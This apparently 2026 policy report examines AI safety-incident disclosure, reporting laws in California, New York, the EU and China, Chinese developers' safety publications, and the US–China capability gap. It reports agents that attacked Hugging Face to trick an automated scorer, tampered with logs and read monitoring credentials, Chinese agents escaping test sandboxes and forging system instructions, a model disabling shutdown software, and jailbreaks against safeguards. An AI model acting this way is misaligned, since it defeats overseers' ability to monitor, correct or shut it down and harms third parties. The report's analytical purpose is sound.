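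Fear of lawsuits is a plausible cause of the 29-day delay. By late August, while OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Australia did not, 15 American states had told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama had sent a subpoena. Lawyers in that position usually want to review anything the company sends out. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI committed a crime, and Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions. But Anthropic disclosed its own breaches quickly, even though it also risked being sued.

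Anthropic, which sold shares to the public this autumn, disclosed three breaches in July and a fourth in September, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to hide bad news.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that developers do not always keep safety failures secret. OpenAI published a 37-page report and asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, which developers normally keep secret. METR and Redwood then published 91 pages of their own.

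METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's July statement that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They found that the agents could already produce answers. The agents spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. An agent that alters the records of its own actions to hide its cheating should worry a developer more than one that only cheats.

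OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their investigation left out the warnings in May and June. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents, and that Hugging Face had published a more technical account four weeks earlier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

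Rivalry probably did most of its damage before anyone knew of a breach, because it made careful monitoring seem expensive. Once a developer knew of a breach, it could largely choose when to disclose it, and the timing varied between companies. A legal deadline for disclosure would remove that choice.

### What the laws require

These developers have had reporting duties under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

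| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Broadly the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Broadly the same | "Serious incidents" |
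| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
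| Secrets | Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | Similar redactions | Officials must protect trade secrets; the act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security |

#### California

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. A catastrophe is a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes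 deception in tests designed to provoke it.

The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside all four. Nobody was hurt, and the controls the model bypassed belonged to the Australian government. Nothing published shows the model deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it, and the report would have gone to emergency officials in California, not to anyone in Australia.

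The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the fourth definition. The agents tampered with records of their actions and evaded automated security checks. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. Either way, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after it identified its agents.

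SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few duties that apply to models that are never released, though the summaries aren't published.

Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and seeks money and a court order to stop the practices, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Such a claim doesn't depend on SB 53's narrow list of incidents. Days earlier, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, demanding that they suspend AI development.

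#### New York and Illinois

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed on 15 August if the RAISE Act had been in force and the Medicare breach had qualified. The second condition is harder to meet because the final version of the act largely copies California's definitions, and the shorter deadline applies only to reportable incidents.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors can examine a company's monitoring before a serious failure. For example, an auditor visiting OpenAI in June might have asked why nobody had stopped the tests after models reached the internet in May. But an audit is a poor way to warn the owner of a hacked website, who needs to know within hours.

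The legislators who wrote all three state laws accept that legislation may be too slow. In September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent verification.

#### The European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which explains how companies can comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

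If the Medicare breach had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five days would have ended on 17 August. But The Next Web notes that the duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the market. The model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use only, and the act also excludes most research and testing before a model's release. The same gap covers the prototype that did most of the work at Hugging Face. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and because OpenAI has since released it, European regulators might be able to apply the act.

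The gap matters most for the internal models that developers use to automate AI research.

#### Promises

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, came in September, 19 days after OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Companies face no fine for breaking the accord, so even if it had come earlier, it could not have compelled OpenAI to tell Australia anything. For the same reason, it needs no exceptions for trade secrets.

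OpenAI has also set rules for itself. In its framework of 16 September, it promises to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. The framework came with six examples of misbehaving models but did not mention the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. Security is a good reason to delay publication until the flaw is fixed, but not to delay telling the organisation that has to fix it.

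None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to warn Australia. They require developers to report to their regulators, not to victims, and most count an event as an incident only once it has caused harm. Australia's breach-notification law covers personal information and requires whoever holds that information to give notice. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

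Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to also require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description quite well. But monitoring would not have helped anyone in Australia unless the law also required developers to tell the third party.

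### Employees who speak up

When the law doesn't require a company to report a failure, its employees may be the only people who can report it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

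The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on general employment law, and an employee of a contractor such as Irregular would not be covered either. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not interviews with journalists, so it did not protect the people who described unreleased models to Axios in November.

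An OpenAI employee who read the Medicare entry on 12 August might have wanted to tell Australia. A breach of a statistics portal is hardly a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had probably not broken SB 53 by keeping quiet. California's general whistleblower law might have protected the employee, since it covers reports to the authorities of suspected violations of state or federal law. But it protects a report to an American authority much more clearly than an email to the Australian government.

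New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's ordinary labour law. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

### The argument from China

Opponents have often said that these laws would help China. In 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Kwon wrote to its sponsor that AI mattered too much to American competitiveness and national security for states to regulate it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later campaigned against Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, saying that state laws like his would give China a chance to win. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department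 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries. In September 2026, after the breaches had become public, he again rejected limits on AI and said he was more concerned about losing the lead over China.

One reasonable argument against state-by-state incident reporting is that fifty different definitions of an incident would waste the time of people who could be fixing models. State offices that collect confidential reports about unreleased models would also attract foreign spies, and few of those offices can defend themselves as well as a technology company can.

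But the duties in SB 53 are light. Having to report an incident within 15 days doesn't stop a training run, and the maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the extra duties begin. SB 53 also lets developers meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. The China argument is stronger against laws that would slow development, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed, than against a duty to report safety failures.

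Failing to report a flaw can also help an adversary. The Medicare portal stayed online for 89 days after the breach, still with the flaw that OpenAI's model had found. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the flaw and the agency responsible for the portal did not. Any foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw could have used it. Kwon, who had opposed California's bill in 2024, told the Australian inquiry in October 2026 that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

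## What Chinese developers publish about safety

Chinese developers often let anyone download their best models but seldom publish safety test results for them. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and the companies had published only nine of those results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model, even a toxicity score, but not a company's general claim that it had tested the model.

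The 3.6% figure may overstate the gap between China and the United States. It includes years of early models that could do little harm, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish system cards for some major launches but not for everything. SemiAnalysis's more important finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

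### From DeepSeek V3.2 to Tencent's Hy4

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said the model came close to the best American ones. It published the weights and a system card, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the card did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. Transformer doubted that V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that some later model will be, and that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing its weights.

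DeepSeek had published unflattering safety results before. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a finding from deep in the company's technical papers that jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" had fixed this, yet testers at the China Media Project easily got its R1 model to give instructions for making anthrax and napalm. Such a system would protect only DeepSeek's own service anyway, because people who run the weights themselves can leave it out.

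In 2026 Chinese developers disclosed more, mostly about agents that misbehaved during training and testing. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Xiaomi, Z.ai (Zhipu's other name) and DeepSeek described agents using network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, said its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the company had blocked other routes. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems, but did not disclose that the model tends to leave its test environment to look for answers. In August the American startup Frontier Security tested K3 in an environment that mistakenly allowed access to a few websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

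None of these papers describes an agent breaking into another organisation, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and no outside tester has found such a case. Chinese developers may have had no such accident, or they may have had one and not disclosed it.

Z.ai went further in August, when it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and let vetted security partners examine it. But the delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI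 and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Other companies followed in the autumn. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data for its Hy4 model, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Filtering suits open-weight models better than teaching them to refuse, because anyone can retrain them, and restoring missing knowledge takes more work than removing refusals.

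Tencent also published an 81-page system card for Hy4. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, but the model's weights had been available since April. The assessment can improve the next model, but it came too late to inform the decision to release V4 Pro.

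### What open weights let outsiders check

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without the developer's help or permission. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips in April. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's benchmark results to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then ran tests chosen in advance, including some that were not public. DeepSeek's figures made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

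CAISI has tested the safeguards of Chinese models as well as their capabilities. It found that GLM-5.2 helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that UK testers could get round DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking just by asking again.

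British and American agencies jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall ability was less certain. K3 scored 32% on turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks involving flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. According to CAISI, they left K3's on, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks.

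CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, so its results deserve scrutiny. Anyone with enough chips can check them by repeating the public tests, because the models' weights are open.

Chinese groups also test Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

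Fangcun's chief executive told the state newspaper Global Times that outsiders can examine open-weight models more fully than closed ones (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). That is true of the finished model, but the weights don't reveal what the developer's own tests found, what went wrong in training or what its unreleased models can do. A researcher with the weights of GLM-5.3 can measure how well it hacks, but can't learn from them whether an earlier version broke into someone's network.

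Publishing weights also removes most ways of correcting a mistake. A company with a closed model can ban a dangerous user, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor its use. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was eventually taken down after researchers discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate.

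*Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in stages and opening them only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Z.ai's two-week delay was a modest step towards this.

### How Chinese companies compare

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of those areas.

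| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | D- | F |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company reports about its own tests. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms, which includes benchmarks that outsiders can run. This suggests that the Chinese companies lag further behind in reporting than in how their models behave. xAI and Mistral scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba overall, so a company's nationality is a poor predictor of its score.

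The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before GLM-5.3 and Hy4 came out. It also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. The grades therefore partly measure how far a company cooperates with the institute and shares its views.

Concordia AI runs its own tests and publishes the trends it finds. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

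### What the state requires, and what it sees

A company generally has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found telecoms operators, universities and state media on the registry alongside AI companies. A national standard adds safety requirements, such as keeping personal information out of training data. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry. China's binding rules mainly cover AI applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

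The AI Safety Governance Framework does address those capabilities, but it is voluntary. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, drafted the first version in 2024 as a set of recommended practices, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2025 version was a response to the spread of open-source models and to reasoning models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also included a warning, quoted in Mint, that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with humans for control.

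The 2025 version had already described loss of control, although Thorbecke credits the 2026 version with adding it. The newer version is more specific about how it might begin, listing models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, conceal their abilities or bypass safety controls. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could turn some of this into legal duties.

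Rules from 2025 already require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville describes how this preference for official channels affected Z.ai. The company had launched a public ledger of 2,436 security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in 269 open-source projects. It said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

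Official test results can be similarly hard for customers to use, because they often don't show which models are risky. In July 2025 the state-affiliated institute CAICT evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one a controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two in some other category. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's published results don't name the models.

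China has no obvious public counterpart to CAISI. It launched an association in February 2025 as its answer to foreign AI safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models.

### Will Chinese models stay open?

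In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Nine days later Xi endorsed "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Open models attract users and goodwill abroad for Chinese companies, and help those that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Beijing issued new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

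Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, and Webster thinks this is probably because it sells cloud services. It published the weights of Qwen 3.8, but Thorbecke reports that it has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. If other companies do the same without publishing more tests, outsiders will lose their best way to check Chinese models.

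The government has also tried to limit what researchers reveal in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information about China's progress. This makes it harder for scientists to maintain the informal contacts through which they often share warnings.

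### Why Chinese developers report so little

One explanation is that Chinese models were too weak to need tests for catastrophic risks. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed remote, according to Mint. Z.ai's delay and Tencent's long system card fit this explanation, since both came soon after Chinese models became good at hacking. But Moonshot released K3's weights even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, so greater capability doesn't always make a developer more cautious.

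A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation. DeepSeek is small, but SemiAnalysis also counted releases from Alibaba and Tencent, which are among China's largest companies.

Habits and rules explain more about what Chinese developers publish. Qian told the Journal that Chinese researchers lack the American culture of evaluating a model's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for "complete passivity" in leaving long-term safety to the government. A company that defines safety as whatever regulators require has little reason to publish a bioweapons-risk test they don't require. Laws now require more of American developers.

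State secrecy explains missing accident reports better than it explains missing test results. Z.ai's ledger shows how official channels can replace public ones, but Tencent published its system card without reported objection from Beijing. Pressure to catch up surely discourages slow testing, but American companies are racing too and still publish much more.

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers' long silence was mostly due to rules and habits, and that reporting changed in 2026 because models became more capable. If the planned AI law requires tests for dangerous capabilities and reporting then rises quickly even among companies with weaker models, the rules were probably the main obstacle.

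### How each side uses the other's secrecy

American supporters of racing can point to Chinese developers' silence about safety. Transformer, which favours safety testing, conceded that DeepSeek's missing evaluations strengthened the case for tighter chip controls and for American companies to cut corners, since dangerous models would exist anyway. Uncertainty about how fast China is progressing has a similar effect. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called it one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, apparently matching a recent Claude model at agentic work, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's strongest models. Thorbecke, however, argues that China's recent safety work weakens the American claim that competition with China makes slowing down impossible.

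In China, the argument is more often about American motives than about missing test results. China Daily called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Beijing's push to match Mythos suggests that a powerful American model with restricted access can also spur China on.

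China also relies on American disclosure. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first because they are ahead. Officials in Beijing may therefore think they can keep allowing open releases and intervene once something goes wrong in the United States. This approach works only if American developers disclose their failures before Chinese models can repeat them. In the week or so before OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack, Chinese developers could have released the weights of another model.

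## How large the lead is and how it could grow quickly

The best publicly released American AI models are roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The figure depends on what the tests measure and on how analysts turn test scores into months.

### Counting the months

Analysts usually measure the lead by how long ago a closed American model first reached the score of a new open-weight or Chinese model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with a general index of difficult tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. This method does not measure the leader's progress since then. By June, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

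Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher that November, so Kimi was about five months behind. On average, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months. Epoch AI had put the average at three months in October 2025.

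Some Chinese models are closed, but this hardly affects the estimate. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day.

Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap is therefore four months by one method and more than eight by another. Timing may explain part of this discrepancy, since a new open-weight model is closest to the leaders on the day it is released, and the gap then grows until the next one.

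The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking ability. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

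Other evaluators find larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, six to seven months behind. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind across several fields. Measuring the gap in months can understate the difference on the hardest tasks. In the joint British and American test of attacks on known flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

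Some tests make the gap look much smaller. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models were only 3% behind on a general test called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. When scores are that high, there is little room for a gap to show. The gap is wider on an index where no model is near the maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on it in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

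Developers can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's four-month lag, the real lag would be nearly eight months. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, however, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly.

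David Sacks's claim that the US was six to nine months ahead is higher than Epoch's average but close to several other estimates. Rodriguez, who quotes him, estimates a lead of six and a half months based on dozens of tests. American officials have exaggerated the consequences of the lead more than its size.

### What the public figures leave out

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The real lead also depends on how long each side keeps a finished model to itself:

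real lead = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If a Chinese model is released four months after a comparable American one, the real lead depends on how long each developer held its model before release. If the American developer held its model for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the Chinese developer held its model for one month, the real lead is ten months. If both held their models for seven months, the real lead is four months.

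Outsiders rarely know how long developers in either country hold a model before releasing it. There is more evidence of strong unreleased models on the American side, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to having them. Chinese companies have fewer chips to spare for models they don't release. The public figures therefore probably understate the American lead, but outsiders can't tell by how much, and they also couldn't tell if a Chinese developer had an unexpectedly strong model it hadn't released.

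### How a constant lead can widen

How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles every D months and the follower stays L months behind, the leader is always L/D doublings ahead, so its ability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lead | With an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
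| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

The follower in this table never falls further behind in time, but if progress speeds up for both sides, the gap in what their models can do still widens.

The formula needs a measure of ability that can double. Researchers often use the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. For hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the best models of early 2026 at just over three hours. It finds that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that the Chinese model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The American lead is therefore one doubling, so GLM-5 should manage tasks of about an hour and a half. If the length doubled every month instead and GLM-5 stayed 5.7 months behind, the American models could handle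 tasks 52 times as long as GLM-5 could.

Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't double a country's power. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, a model that can handle two-hour tasks may be no more useful than one that can handle one-hour tasks. More computing power can also make a model more capable. When researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use far more tokens on tasks it had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the measured lead.

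The formula also assumes that the follower speeds up as the leader did, a few months later, but the follower may not be able to. Suppose ability doubles every four months on both sides and the leader is four months ahead, so it is twice as capable. The leader then automates its research and its ability begins to double every month, while the follower continues at the old rate. Six months later, the leader's ability has doubled six times and the follower's one and a half times, so the leader is about 45 times as capable.

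Measuring the lead in months can understate how much it has grown. The leader passed the follower's present level five and a half months ago, so the measured lag has grown only from 4 months to 5.5. Anyone watching for a runaway lead should also track the difference in what the models can do.

### Is the doubling time falling?

AI progress on hacking seems to be speeding up. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates the strongest models of 2026, put the doubling time at roughly eight months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. Two jumps are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with faster progress.

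It is harder to show that AI itself is causing the acceleration. The main evidence is company claims, such as OpenAI's that it has an automated research intern, and METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI credits automation with only part of its 2026 pretraining gains, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of that year's models.

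According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He compares this to the sudden run of results in mathematics.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, while a researcher with an idea for training a model has to test it on chips, and large trials take weeks. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that writes the code ten times faster cuts the total time to 55% of what it was, which makes the research 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments needed, for instance by guessing better which ideas will work.

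Recursive self-improvement would keep accelerating only if each doubling of ability took less time than the one before. Better models find ideas faster, but the remaining ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up.

The speed of progress depends heavily on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on) never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. In practice, chips and electricity would run out first. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the limit is 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, progress slows even though AI is doing the research, and ten doublings take 64 months instead of the 40 they would take at a steady pace.

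Nobody has observed enough doublings under automated research to tell which of these is closest. In Epoch's data on released models, the gap between closed and open-weight models grew only from 7 points in autumn 2025 to 8 the following spring. If a runaway had begun by then, it had not reached the models that companies sell. The evidence supports a fall in the doubling time for hacking from perhaps nine months to under six, but not yet a doubling time of one month.

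### What narrows a lead and what widens it

A rival that stole the leading model's weights would catch up immediately. It would soon fall behind again if the leader could double its model's ability every month and the rival could not. If the stolen model could do AI research, it would speed up the rival's progress too, provided the rival had enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.

Distillation works more slowly, and only on models that the follower can query. The Decoder suggests that reliance on it may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the American models. If the American models refuse most requests for help with attacks, their answers contain little hacking knowledge to copy.

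Chinese developers also use American models as research tools, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. They therefore benefit automatically from some of any American speed-up. Published papers also help them, as does knowing that something is possible.

China's biggest shortage is chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Rodriguez puts America's total AI computing power at about 16 times China's. The gap in model performance is much smaller. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored less than two points lower six months later. The computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but a developer that is catching up clearly needs fewer chips than the one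 in the lead.

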